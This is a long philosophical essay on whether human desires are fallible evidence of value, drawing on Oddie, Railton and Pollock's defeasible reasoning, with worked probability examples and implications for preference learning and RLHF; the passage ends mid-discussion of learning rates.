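# Human desires as fallible evidence of value, and what this means for learning from preferences

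## What it means for a desire to be evidence

A desire is evidence of value if a person's wanting something makes it more likely that the thing is good. This evidence is fallible because people want things that turn out to be worthless or harmful, and fail to want things that would do them good. The philosophers Graham Oddie and Peter Railton both defend the idea that desires are evidence of value. Oddie argues that to want something is for it to appear good to the person who wants it, and Railton argues that experience corrects desires.

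In preference learning, a common way of training AI systems, developers collect human choices or comparisons, use them to estimate a score for each possible output or outcome, and train a system to raise that score. If desires are evidence of what is good, the system may learn something about what is good; otherwise, it learns only what people tend to choose.

### Desire, preference, choice and value

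The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a person who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel the urge to do so if she has to wait, enjoy the thought of tea, find her mind going back to it, and think that tea seems like a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these are part of desire itself and which only tend to accompany it. On the most widely held theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Even on that theory, a person can want something and do nothing. In the same entry, Janet craves a mango but has none in the house and does not feel like going shopping, so nobody watching her would know that she wants one.

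How easily a desire can count as evidence depends partly on what a desire is. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) contrasts the motivational conception, on which desire is essentially an inclination to act, with an evaluative one, on which to desire something is to see it in a positive light. If desire is a kind of evaluation, it can be accurate or inaccurate about its object. A desire that is only an inclination to act might still be evidence of value, in the way that a dog's pulling towards the kitchen is evidence of food, but someone would have to show that such inclinations are directed at good things often enough.

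The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, so "Ann prefers X to Y" does not entail that X is better than Y. It is comparative because it ranks one thing against another, so Ann can prefer X to Y while wanting neither, as a dental patient prefers a filling to an extraction. Someone who learns from a comparison therefore can't tell from it alone whether either option was good, since picking the better of two bad answers leaves the same record as picking the better of two good ones.

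A choice is the observable act of picking an option. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, without reference to states of mind, but economists have largely not followed him. One problem is that people have preferences about things they cannot choose between, such as which lottery prize they would like to win. Another is that choices depend on more than preferences. A student's choice of degree also depends on what she believes the degree will lead to. Choices depend on the other available options too, as in the encyclopedia's example of Erna, a dinner guest who would like some fruit. When the bowl holds a single apple, she politely takes nothing. When the bowl also holds an orange, she takes the apple. An observer who inferred from her first choice that she was indifferent to apples would be mistaken.

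Value is how good something is. Some philosophers think that what is good for a person consists in having their desires satisfied, and others think it consists in material conditions or in states of mind such as happiness. The word "value" is neutral between these views.

### The chain a learner runs backwards

How good a thing is affects whether people want it, because they try it, or hear about it from others who have. What they want then affects what they choose, together with their beliefs and the options open to them. The influence runs in one direction:

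value → desire → choice

A learner, whether a friend looking for a birthday present or a computer program, sees only what a person chooses. To find out about value, the learner has to work backwards, inferring from the choice what the person probably wanted, and from that desire how good the thing probably is.

These inferences can fail separately. Suppose a man eats a poisonous mushroom because he falsely believes it is safe. He wanted a meal, which was a reasonable thing to want, and an observer who concludes that he wanted poison has misread his choice. A compulsive gambler who returns to the machine every evening really does want to play, so an observer would be right to infer that desire but wrong to conclude that playing is good for him. Learning what the first man believed about the mushroom would correct the first mistake, but learning more about what the gambler wants would not correct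 the second, because it would only confirm that he wants to play.

### Defeasible evidence

Evidence is defeasible when it supports a conclusion but further information can cancel or outweigh that support. The standard account comes from the epistemologist John Pollock, whose *Defeasible Reasoning* starts with perception. If a wall looks grey to me, it is reasonable for me to believe that it is grey, though it may be a white wall in dim light. If I find out about the light, I have to give up my conclusion but not my evidence, because the wall still looks grey. In a deductive argument, by contrast, I cannot rationally reject the conclusion while keeping all the premises.

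Pollock distinguishes two kinds of defeater, which is information that can make us withdraw a conclusion. One kind, an undercutting defeater, is information that a piece of evidence is not a reliable sign in the case at hand. Suppose I believe a wall is red because it looks red, and then learn that red lamps are shining on it. The wall's appearance is no longer a reliable sign of its color, but the lamps are no reason to think that the wall is *not* red, since a red wall would look red under them too. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) describes an undercutting defeater as a reason to doubt that the evidence would not be as it is unless the conclusion were true.

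In another case, there are no lamps, but the decorator, whom I trust, tells me that she painted the wall white. Her testimony is a rebutting defeater because it gives me a reason for the opposite conclusion, without casting doubt on my eyesight or the lighting.

Defeaters can themselves be defeated. In Pollock's example, an observer has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells the observer that not all swans are white, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, whom the observer regards as very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts Herbert's testimony and reinstates the original conclusion, although Simon has said nothing about swans.

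The evidence a desire provides can be undercut or rebutted. A smoker trying to quit may want a cigarette, but nicotine withdrawal would make her want one whether or not it was good for her. That fact about the desire's source undercuts it as evidence. Medical evidence about the effects of smoking rebuts the claim that smoking would be good for her.

### The same distinction in odds

Pollock's theory specifies which conclusions a reasoner should accept. A learner that has to act under uncertainty also needs to know how much to change its confidence in them. McGrath notes in *Undercutting Defeat* that defeat includes cases where a justification only gets weaker, and probabilities can represent this weakening.

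Take an option that is as likely to be good as not. Suppose that people want such an option with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.4 if it is not. (The figures are invented.) Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives

odds after = odds before × P(desire if good) / P(desire if not good)

The odds before are 1:1 and the ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so the odds after are 2:1. Learning that someone wants the option raises the probability that it is good from 0.5 to 0.67.

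The strength of this evidence depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If they had been 0.2 and 0.1, so that few people wanted the option whether or not it was good, one person's desire would have been equally strong evidence. The resulting probability that the option is good also depends on the starting probability. If only one in ten options of that kind is good, the same desire raises the probability from 0.10 to just 0.18.

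Now suppose the learner discovers that this person has a craving, which would produce the desire with probability 0.9 whether or not the option is good. The ratio becomes 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the probability that the option is good returns to 0.5, where it would have been if the learner had never heard about the desire. The craving has undercut the desire as evidence, but the learner has no new reason to think the option bad. The desire is now *more* probable than it was and yet worthless as evidence, so a learner can infer little from how common a desire is about how much weight to give it.

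If the learner only suspects a craving, and gives it an even chance before learning of the desire, the effect is partial. The desire then has a probability of 0.85 if the option is good (halfway between 0.8 and 0.9) and 0.65 if it is not, so the probability that the option is good is about 0.57.

Rebuttal, unlike undercutting, leaves a desire with some weight as evidence. Suppose there is no craving, but independent evidence, perhaps a clinical trial, favours "not good" by four to one. The odds are now 2:1 × 1:4 = 1:2, a probability of 0.33, whereas the trial alone would give 0.20. If the craving is present as well as the trial, the probability is 0.20, because an undercut desire adds nothing. A learner that cannot tell an undercut desire from one that other evidence merely outweighs will therefore get the wrong answer even when it has all the other evidence right.

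All of this assumes the learner can see the desire. Suppose instead that it sees only a choice, and that people pick the option with probability 0.9 when they want it and 0.3 when they do not, perhaps out of habit or politeness. Combining these figures with the probabilities of wanting a good or bad option, the choice has probability 0.78 if the option is good and 0.54 if it is not. Seeing the choice then raises the probability that the option is good only to 0.59, compared with 0.67 if the learner had seen the desire itself.

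An answer near 0.5 can still be useful. Pollock argues that a reasoner facing a tie should record its ignorance and take it into account when making decisions. A doctor whose evidence is evenly split between two diseases should not pick one at random and treat it, because the wrong treatment may do more harm than no treatment.

### What preference learning does

The goal in chess is easy to specify. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) does so completely by assigning 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one, and 0 to everything else. Nobody knows how to write such a list of scores for giving good advice, and a system that pursues a slightly wrong list can do a great deal of damage. This is the main reason for learning the scores from people.

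In learning from preferences, people compare a system's outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and say which is better. Alternatively, someone records what people do. Developers use these data to fit a reward model, a function that scores each output, so that the outputs people picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. They then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. For large language models, which generate text in response to a prompt, the usual version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some methods skip the reward model and train the system directly on the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls these direct alignment algorithms.

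Fitting the reward model means inferring desires from choices, which requires an assumption about how the two are related, and that assumption can be wrong. Van Roy describes an experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, published in 2017, in which people compared short clips of play from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player needs a key and has to climb a ladder to reach it, but the trained system climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled there. Van Roy's diagnosis is that people's choices reflected what they expected the climb to lead to, while the reward model was fitted as though they valued the climb itself.

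A choice may also have no desire behind it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators, the people who do the comparing and rating, often answer without holding any real opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the verdicts depended heavily on doubtful answers, though not that the remaining annotators were right.

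No step in the training procedure infers what is valuable from what people desire. Developers train the system on the scores, and whether high-scoring outputs are good is a separate question. Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the people who design these systems rarely say what role the annotators' judgments are supposed to play. The judgments might be evidence of some fact, including a fact about what a community believes or prefers. Annotators might instead be standing in for the designers, answering as the designers would, or they might have some authority to decide how the system behaves, as representatives of the public. An annotator who says which of two answers she prefers could be doing any of these things, and it makes sense to ask how reliable she is only if she is supplying evidence.

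If desires are evidence of value, does that justify training AI systems on human choices? And how should a learner discount misleading desires?

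## Oddie's case that desires are appearances of the good

Graham Oddie argues that for something to seem good to a person is just for her to want it. On his view, another drink can seem good to someone who believes she has had enough, just as a straight stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight.

*Value, Reality, and Desire* (Oddie, 2005) builds a theory of value on this comparison with perception, and Oddie has defended it in later papers. He claims that:

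- A thing can seem good to someone who does not believe that it is good.
- To desire a thing is for it to seem good in some way. Similarly, to be averse to it is for it to seem bad, and to prefer it to something else is for it to seem better.
- How good things seem is evidence of how good they are, so a desire gives the person who has it a defeasible reason to believe that its object is good.

Oddie points out in "Desire and the Good", his chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017), that desires could be appearances of value even if those appearances were never accurate. The claim that desires are appearances is compatible with nihilism, on which nothing has value, and with idealism, on which value reduces to what people desire. Oddie himself is a realist who thinks that facts about value do not depend on anyone's mind and that value affects people. On his view, when someone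 correctly sees a thing as good, its goodness is among the causes of her desire, much as a rose's redness is among the causes of its looking red.

### Why "it's good, but I don't want it" sounds odd

One of Oddie's arguments compares two sentences. The sentence "x is good, but he has no desire for x" is not strange. Saying "x is good, but I have no desire for x" is stranger, although the sentences differ only in who lacks the desire.

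Oddie resists the common explanation that calling something good commits the speaker to wanting it at least a little, because it suggests that value judgments merely express attitudes, and he thinks they state facts. Another explanation is that "x is good" implies that the speaker has a *reason* to desire x, so if she denies desiring it, she seems to ignore a reason she has just acknowledged. Oddie prefers to explain the oddity by how people usually find out what is good. Someone who believes that a rose is red usually believes it because the rose looks red to her. Similarly, someone usually believes that x is good because x seems good to her, which on Oddie's view means that she wants x. If she says she doesn't want it, listeners will wonder what grounds she has for calling it good. They won't wonder this if she says that someone else doesn't want it, because nobody expects her belief to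 rest on his desires.

Chappell (2007), reviewing *Value, Reality and Desire*, notes that the oddity disappears when the speaker has other grounds, such as testimony. Someone with no ear for opera can say that a production is good, because a critic she trusts has praised it, and add that she has no desire to go. Oddie can accept this because he identifies desires with experiences of value, not beliefs about it. But the comparison with the rose limits what the argument can show. "The rose is red, but it does not seem red to me" is only marginally odder than "The rose is red, but it does not seem red to her." If the sentence about value is much odder than the one about the rose, something besides the speaker's usual grounds must explain the difference, and both explanations that Oddie rejects are candidates.

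### Why desires might be the data

Oddie also argues that knowing what is valuable requires data. Purely formal principles about value are not enough. One such principle is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A nihilist can accept all of these principles, so they cannot show that pleasure is better than pain. Beliefs about value cannot be the basic data either, because they need justification themselves. For physical objects, perception can end the regress of justification because perceiving something is different from believing it. A rose can look pink to someone who believes that she is looking at a white rose through tinted glasses. Desires are independent of belief in the same way. A drunk man may want something while knowing that drink has distorted how good it seems. Oddie grants that this argument is not decisive, since certain emotions might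 supply the data instead.

In his book, Oddie also argued that a desired thing seems good because it seems to need pursuing, and the good just is what needs pursuing. He now thinks this is a bad argument. The same reasoning fails for the morning star, which appears to be the brightest body in the morning sky. That body is also the brightest in the evening sky, but the morning star does not appear to be the brightest body in the evening sky.

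Oddie instead offers an argument from fitting attitudes. Some philosophers hold that a thing is good if and only if it is fitting to favour it, and Oddie asks what sort of attitude favouring must be for this to be true. Suppose a demon threatens the world with disaster unless people admire him. They ought to admire him even though he isn't admirable, so an attitude can be obligatory without being fitting. Oddie concludes that a fitting attitude is an accurate one, and that favouring a thing must therefore represent it as good.

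A world could contain happy egrets but never contain anyone who favours anything. This world must have some degree of value, so some attitude must fit it. That attitude cannot be delight, because taking delight in a state of affairs requires believing that it obtains, and anyone who favoured the egret world while believing it to be actual would have to believe that nobody favours anything. So favouring a state cannot require believing that it obtains. Desiring a state does not require this belief, and if desires are appearances of value, they also represent their objects as good. Oddie concludes that the simplest hypothesis is that favouring is desiring.

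The egret argument rules out less than Oddie suggests. It shows that favouring a state cannot involve believing that the state *obtains*. But someone can believe that the egret world *would be good* without believing that it is the actual world, so desires could still be beliefs about what is good. The reasons to think they are appearances instead are the argument about data and the fact, if it is one, that people often want what they do not believe to be good.

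### From seeming good to being good

Oddie argues that if desires are appearances of value, they are also evidence of value, because X's seeming to be F is defeasible evidence that X is F. Michael Huemer calls a principle of this kind phenomenal conservatism. It holds that if something seems to a person to be so, she has at least some justification for believing it, as long as she has no defeaters. One reason to accept the principle is that people have little to go on besides appearances. Someone who doubts that a stick in water is as bent as it looks relies on other appearances, such as how the stick feels when she runs a finger along it.

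Some seemings have bad sources, which is a difficulty for Huemer's principle. Suppose a man has spent his savings on a plot of land, and the soil looks rich to him because he cannot bear the thought that he wasted the money. A critic of the principle will say that the look of the soil gives him no justification for believing the land is fertile, because otherwise he could turn a wish into evidence just by letting it affect how things look to him.

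Oddie gives the example of Radiowoman, a counterpart to Warren Quinn's man who switches on radios without wanting to. Radiowoman wants every radio near her to be on because a demon has implanted this desire in her. Oddie says that if she found out about the demon, she would know that her desires were not reliable signs of goodness. They would be like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal. Once someone knows about the illusion, how the lines look gives her no reason to believe that they differ in length. In Pollock's terms, she has an undercutting defeater.

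It is less clear what to say if she never finds out. Oddie calls her desire defective even then, assuming that it isn't in fact good for the radios to be on, and he allows that inaccuracy may destroy a desire's power to give reasons. But inaccuracy and a bad source are different faults. A demon might happen to implant a desire for something good. Huemer's principle implies that Radiowoman has some justification for her belief until she has grounds for suspicion, and the critic says she has none however things seem to her. This is a disagreement about whether *she* is reasonable. Both sides can agree that anyone who knows about the demon should give her desire no weight. (Whether an observer who knows nothing about the demon inherits any of her justification is a separate question.)

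Oddie can hold that people base beliefs about value on desires without endorsing wishful thinking, which is believing that something is *true* because one wants it to be. A woman who wants the rain to stop, and concludes that it will, is thinking wishfully. If she concludes that it would be *good* if the rain stopped, she is doing what Oddie thinks people normally do when they learn about value. A problem does arise when one desire produces another. The man who wants not to have wasted his savings may start wanting to be a farmer, and this new desire is poor evidence that farming would be good for him.

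### Wanting what seems bad

Malicious people seem to be counterexamples to the appearance thesis. Chappell's example is Iago, who hates a man for his goodness: "He hath a daily beauty in his life / That makes me ugly". Iago experiences something as good and does not desire it. (Chappell applies the line to Othello. Iago says it about Cassio, but this doesn't affect the example.)

Oddie's later papers contain an answer, because he does not claim that all appearances of value are desires. He takes desires to be for states, such as being in Kyoto, and suggests that the right response to some other valuable things may be to love or cherish them. This weakens the argument from the odd sentence, which assumed that someone who experiences a thing as good will desire it. It matters less for the use of desires as evidence. If things can seem good to people who do not desire them, the *absence* of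 a desire shows little, but a desire that someone has can still be an appearance of value.

Satan is a harder case. In *Paradise Lost* he says "Evil, be thou my good", and he appears to want what seems bad to him. Oddie allows that Satan can desire what he *believes* to be evil, but thinks that desiring what one *experiences* as evil comes close to a contradiction, unless Satan is in inner conflict. Chappell finds this awkward and suggests that Oddie claim only that desiring a thing is *typically* experiencing it as good. Someone who only wants to use desires as evidence can accept this weaker claim, since evidence can sometimes be wrong. But then it matters which desires are the exceptions. If a man wants something out of pure malice, because it seems bad to him, his desire is evidence that it is bad.

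Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker go further and deny that wanting something has to involve valuing it at all. In Lauria and Deonna's summary of their argument, someone can want to tell a joke that she knows it would be bad to tell, or want to watch a film without having made up her mind about its value. She can also want to go to the kitchen for a drink without representing this as good in any way. The joke and the film are problems for the view that desires are beliefs about value, but they aren't clearly problems for Oddie, since a joke can seem worth telling to someone who knows it isn't. The trip to the kitchen is more difficult for him, because it may never seem good to her. Oddie could say that it seems good to her without her noticing, but it is hard to see how she could base a belief on an appearance she hasn't noticed.

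Döring and Eker also doubt that an evaluation makes strange behaviour any easier to understand. If radios seem better to someone when they are on, that is as puzzling as her switching them on. They propose that wanting something involves wider dispositions, such as a tendency to form long-term plans. Lauria and Deonna suggest in reply that an action can be odd and still be justified from the agent's point of view. Given how radios seem to Radiowoman, it might be irrational for her to leave them off. If Döring and Eker are right, anyone who treats desires as evidence of value will need to defend this with something other than the principle that seemings justify beliefs.

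### Are desires beliefs about reasons?

Gregory (2017), in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, agrees with Oddie that desires represent their objects favourably, but thinks desires are beliefs. On his view, to want to do something is to believe that one has a reason to do it, meaning something that counts in favour of doing it. Satan is no problem for this view, because he may well believe he has reasons to do bad things. A heroin addict who thinks she has very little reason to take the drug is no problem either. Gregory suggests that her desire for heroin may be weak but motivate her far more than it should, or that a compulsion, which is not really a desire, drives her to take it.

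Gregory's main argument against the appearance view is that testimony and deliberation change what people want but do not normally change how things appear. Telling someone that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal does not make them look equal. Gregory describes seeing a trailer that made *Conan the Barbarian* look thrilling, but he didn't much want to see the film because he knew from reviews and friends that it was terrible. The trailer for *The King's Speech* looked excruciatingly dull, but he had heard that the film was fantastic and wanted to see it enough to make sacrifices for it. In both cases, his desire depended on his beliefs about the film rather than on how it looked.

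In *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, McCormack (2023) replies that Gregory overestimates how closely desires follow evidence. People normally expect someone to give up a belief when they get strong evidence against it, but they don't expect this of desires. It is ordinary to keep wanting a third coffee before noon after remembering that it will cause nausea. If desires were beliefs, this would be as strange as still believing that a shop is open after reading the sign that says it is closed.

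Desires often change with evidence, though, and McCormack has to explain how an appearance could do so. Suppose that someone wants a coffee, remembers that she has just brushed her teeth, and stops wanting it. McCormack argues that a desire depends on how the person represents the non-evaluative features of a thing, such as its taste and effects, so evidence can change the desire by changing that representation. Once she remembers the toothpaste, she imagines a drink that tastes of coffee and mint, and that drink doesn't seem good to her.

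McCormack argues that perception can change in the same way. In McCormack's example, Giulia is in a forest where every tree is a eucalypt of the same species. The saplings have round leaves and the mature trees have long ones, so she sees the saplings as a different kind of tree. When her friend Valentina explains how the leaves change, Giulia comes to *see* the saplings as young eucalypts.

The same account allows for desires that do not respond to evidence. McCormack thinks that people have a capacity to pick out value by feeling, and that this capacity can misfire. It may be too easily triggered by some values, particularly pleasure, just as a baby's cry stands out from other sounds of the same volume. It may also respond to a combination of features that merely resembles a valuable one. If so, desires for bodily pleasures will be especially likely to persist despite contrary evidence.

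This may not deal with the films. A detailed review of *Conan* could change how Gregory imagines the evening. But "trust me, you should see it" can also make someone want to see a film, even though it gives them almost nothing new to imagine. Gregory adds that if testimony can change how good a thing seems, it is unclear how seemings differ from beliefs. McCormack can answer that they differ when a desire outlasts the corresponding belief.

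How much a desire adds to other evidence depends on which of them is right. If Gregory is right, a man who wants to see *The King's Speech* because his friends praised it has formed a belief based on their praise, so someone who has already heard from the friends learns nothing more about the film from his desire to go. If desires are appearances, a desire can provide information about value that the person's beliefs didn't already contain. On McCormack's account, the man's desire would depend partly on what his friends told him about the film and partly on his own response to a film like that, and only his response would be new evidence.

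### Conflicting desires, and value without desire

If desires are data, a person can refine them as she would other data. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A must have at least one inaccurate preference, because betterness is not circular. Formal principles like this one cannot establish that anything is good, but they can reveal an error in her data. To decide which preference to give up, she needs other information, for example that she formed one preference while drunk, or that she has had the other two for years.

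An idealist would say that what people desire after such refinement just *is* what is good. Oddie disagrees, since he holds that facts about value are not reducible to desires. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the demon gave Radiowoman a complete and consistent set of preferences about radios, they would still be the demon's work. The egret world also has value although nobody in it desires anything. But that example leaves open a more cautious idealism, on which a thing is good if people *would* desire it under the right conditions, since people in the actual world can want there to be happy egrets after they are gone.

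### Value distance

Disagreement between people is a bigger problem for Oddie. If X is better than Y, and an accurate preference represents the better thing as better, then everyone with accurate preferences should prefer X to Y. In *Thinking Globally, Acting Locally* (2014), Oddie calls this consequence incredible.

Erin grew up near some wetlands and has always loved the egrets there. The hedge fund she works for has a controlling share in a development that will destroy the wetlands, so she quits her lucrative job, takes part-time work, and starts a project to save them. Ten thousand miles away, Tammy loves the takahe, a New Zealand bird that people thought was extinct until it was sighted in 1948. She has no aptitude for field work, so she works harder at her job in real estate and donates the extra money to a takahe charity. Erin learns about the takahe. She could go back to the hedge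 fund and send her earnings to the charity, but she has no real desire to.

Suppose that saving the takahe's habitat would do more good, since egrets have plenty of other places to live. Is Erin's preference then mistaken? Oddie points out that we can't defend it by saying that value leaves people some leeway to rank things differently when neither is clearly better, because there is no leeway if the takahe's habitat is worth more.

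Oddie compares desire to visual perspective. If two objects are the same size, the nearer one appears larger, and two people standing in different places can disagree about which appears larger without either misperceiving anything. Oddie suggests that things can also be nearer to or further from a person in value, depending on her connections to them, and that nearer things should loom larger in her desires. Suppose your daughter and a stranger are in equally terrible pain and there is one dose of morphine left. The two pains are equally bad, and Oddie does not think you should believe otherwise, but he thinks it is entirely appropriate for you to prefer that your daughter get the morphine.

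Someone might accept that closeness can break a tie between equally bad pains but deny that it can ever justify preferring the worse of two outcomes. Oddie replies that this would create an inexplicable jump. If distance can affect accurate preferences between two things of exactly equal value, it would be strange for it to have no effect when they are very nearly equal.

A toy model, which is not Oddie's, shows how opposite preferences could both be accurate. Suppose saving the wetlands is worth 8 and saving the takahe is worth 10, and the strength of an accurate desire is the value of its object divided by the object's distance from the person. Each woman is at distance 1 from the cause she loves and distance 2 from the other.

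| | Wetlands (worth 8) | Takahe (worth 10) | Prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erin | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | Wetlands |
| Tammy | 8 ÷ 2 = 4 | 10 ÷ 1 = 10 | Takahe |

An observer who knew the distances could recover the values 8 and 10 from either woman by multiplying each of her desires by its distance. Without the distances, the observer would see only that the two women disagree, which is a problem for pooling people's preferences.

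Nobody knows how to measure these distances, and Oddie admits that the notion of distance in value is, as it stands, "somewhat metaphorical". Without an independent measure, we could justify almost any preference by choosing distances that fit it. For example, if Erin preferred a new car park worth 1 to saving the takahe, we could call her preference accurate by placing the takahe at distance 20.

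Oddie therefore offers an account that does not rely on distance. He suggests that people want to have certain properties themselves, rather than for the world to be a certain way, and these properties can differ in value. Playing Bach's *Goldberg Variations* well is better than paying someone else to play them. Likewise, it may be better for Erin to personally rescue the wetlands she has known since childhood than to fund the rescue of the takahe, even if the takahe's survival matters more. Tammy cannot do what Erin does, because she has no history with the wetlands. So the two women are ranking different options, and both can be right.

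The comparisons depend on the theory that things are valuable in proportion to their richness, or unified complexity, though Oddie is inclined to think that richness is only one kind of goodness. Even without that theory, the account implies that someone who records only that Erin chose the wetlands over the takahe has left out the part of her option that made it worth choosing.

Allan Hazlett takes the rival view that partial attitudes are a kind of illusion. The parent's preference about the morphine would then be natural, persistent and inaccurate, like the look of the Müller-Lyer lines. Hazlett's view does not need a measure of distance, but it implies that nearly every parent's preferences misrepresent what matters. Oddie avoids this by comparing the preference to how large an object appears from where one stands. But ordinary vision largely corrects for distance. A friend who walks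 away takes up less and less of the visual field but does not look as though he is shrinking. Desires do not seem to correct for distance so well. A parent who is certain that the stranger's pain is just as bad as her daughter's will still want the morphine to go to her daughter.

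## Railton's case that experience corrects desires

Peter Railton thinks that people's desires tend to improve with experience. Someone who wants a thing, gets it and finds it disappointing will usually want it less the next time. This is a reason to trust a desire that remains after many trials, whereas Oddie's comparison with perception supports trusting a desire when it first arises. Railton also begins with what is good *for* a particular person, while Oddie's realism concerns value that doesn't depend on anyone's mind.

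### Lonnie and his informed adviser

Lonnie is travelling in a foreign country and feels miserable. He wants something familiar that will settle his stomach, and he craves a tall glass of milk. But he is dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with his homesickness.

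Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, uses this case to explain what it is for something to be good for a person. He imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and who never makes a mistake in reasoning from ends to means. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, and the answer is clear fluids. He asks this rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself because the two are in such different situations. Lonnie-Plus, for example, has no use for more information, since he has it all. A person's good, in Railton's rough summary, is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

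Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the drinks available. His adviser, Lonnie-Plus, would recommend them because he knows those facts, but his opinion doesn't make them good for Lonnie. Railton compares it to the opinion of an expert who knows all the relevant physics and says that a sample of uranium has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The laws of physics and the state of the uranium make the chance one in five, and the expert says so because it is true. If Lonnie's good were simply whatever he wanted, milk would be good for him because he craves it, and it would make no sense to ask how reliable the craving is.

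Nobody can consult Lonnie-Plus, and there may be no single answer about what he would want. Railton replies that we can often say how one new belief would change a desire. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Perhaps full information is just a long series of such changes. Railton admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result. But the order might matter. Someone who learns about the horrors of a war before the courage of the soldiers may end up with a different attitude to enlisting from someone who learns about them in the opposite order.

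On Railton's account, even a perfectly reliable desire would be evidence only about what is good for the person who has it. Railton accepts that some people might, by their nature, need something repulsive to flourish, and that their informed selves would then recommend it. He would say that a cruel desire is morally bad, without insisting that cruelty can never be part of what is good for the person who has the desire.

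### How wants drift towards interests

Lonnie drinks the milk and feels much worse. Later he notices a sign for 7-Up in a shop window and buys a bottle because it is familiar, then another. His mood improves within a few hours. He drinks more that night and wakes up feeling much better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up or something like it. After several trips, he comes to want clear drinks when he feels this way and to dislike the thought of milk, perhaps without knowing why.

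Railton calls this process the wants/interests mechanism. Through trial and error, people keep the wants that lead to satisfactory results and lose the ones that don't. It is an account of how value shapes desire, the first step in the chain from value to desire to choice.

Experience can correct a person's desires only if his good affects how his life goes, whatever he thinks about it. Railton's example is Tad, another traveller in the same condition as Lonnie, who wants clear fluids from the start. Tad drinks them and recovers while Lonnie stays listless, because Tad's wants fitted his interests better. Persuading Lonnie that milk was good for him would not have made him less dehydrated.

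Railton's main reason for believing in the mechanism is evolutionary. Humans act mostly on wants rather than instincts, and if experience could not bring those wants anywhere near what humans need, we would not have survived. He says this argument has the same "breezy plausibility" as the argument that human eyes should be able to detect things the size of our predators. The argument establishes only that people's wants serve them well enough to survive. Railton thinks a person's wants may at any time differ from his interests by any amount, and that people often go through life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests. Culture helps by passing on what other people have learned, but it can also instil wants that are bad for those who acquire them.

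If the account is right, people should ordinarily be better judges of their own interests than others are, and they should get better with experience. They should also agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike and where trial and error works well. Railton says only that these predictions accord with widely held views, and doesn't claim to have tested them. This is weak support, because widely held views can be false.

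### What the man with the radios lacks

In his 1993 essay *Putting Rationality in Its Place*, the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he finds switched off, but not in order to hear music or the news, or to end the silence. According to the theory that wanting something is being disposed to bring it about, this man wants radios to be on. But Quinn thought the disposition gave him no reason to turn them on, and concluded that desires, understood this way, cannot justify actions.

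Railton replied to this and similar attacks in a 2012 address, "That Obscure Object, Desire". According to *Railton, Peter* (2013), a reader's summary of the address, he seems to agree with Quinn about the case but says the man lacks a desire, because desire is an attitude *in favour of* something and the man has no such attitude to radios.

A later essay, "Learning as an Inherent Dynamic of Belief and Desire", Railton's chapter in the collection edited by Lauria and Deonna, gives the full definition. A desire is a compound state in which:

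- The person has some degree of positive feeling towards a possible state of affairs, as she represents it.
- This feeling produces an expectation that the state of affairs will be satisfying or beneficial, and a matching degree of motivation to bring it about.
- The feeling tends to grow stronger or weaker depending on whether the outcome meets, exceeds or disappoints the expectation.

The man with the radios is motivated to turn them on but lacks the other parts of a desire. He expects nothing from having a radio on, so no result can disappoint him, and he would keep turning them on even if every radio played static. His behaviour is no sign that anything is good, because it doesn't depend on the results.

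Railton argues that desires can learn from experience even though, unlike factual beliefs, they are neither true nor false. A degree of confidence is neither true nor false either, but experience can still correct it. For example, someone whose watch sometimes malfunctions in the tropics learns to rely on it less there. A desire can likewise be too strong or too weak for its object, and experience can reduce the discrepancy.

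A defender of the usual view will say that experience corrects only our beliefs. Railton describes a lawyer who always wanted to become a partner in a leading New York firm. She makes partner ahead of schedule and finds that it isn't the life she wants. On the usual view, she wanted a satisfying life all along and has merely discovered that a partnership is a poor means to it.

Railton answers this with David Hume's observation that people are often fully convinced that a distant good is greater than a near one and still want the near one more. Their beliefs are correct, but their desires are out of proportion to the goods' values, so there must be something besides beliefs for experience to correct. The argument doesn't settle the lawyer's case, because she may have had false beliefs about what a partner's life is like. But it shows that a person can have all the right beliefs about what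 is better and still need to learn to want it.

### The correction in numbers

Suppose a woman sees a beautiful advertisement for a restaurant and expects a meal there to be worth 10 to her. Each meal is in fact worth 2. A simple rule of the kind that psychologists use to model learning from errors is

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (experienced value − old expectation)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error she corrects each time. With a rate of one half, her first meal gives an error of 2 − 10 = −8, so her expectation falls by 4, to 6. It falls to 4 after the second meal and to 3 after the third. She still expects slightly too much, but each meal halves the remaining error.

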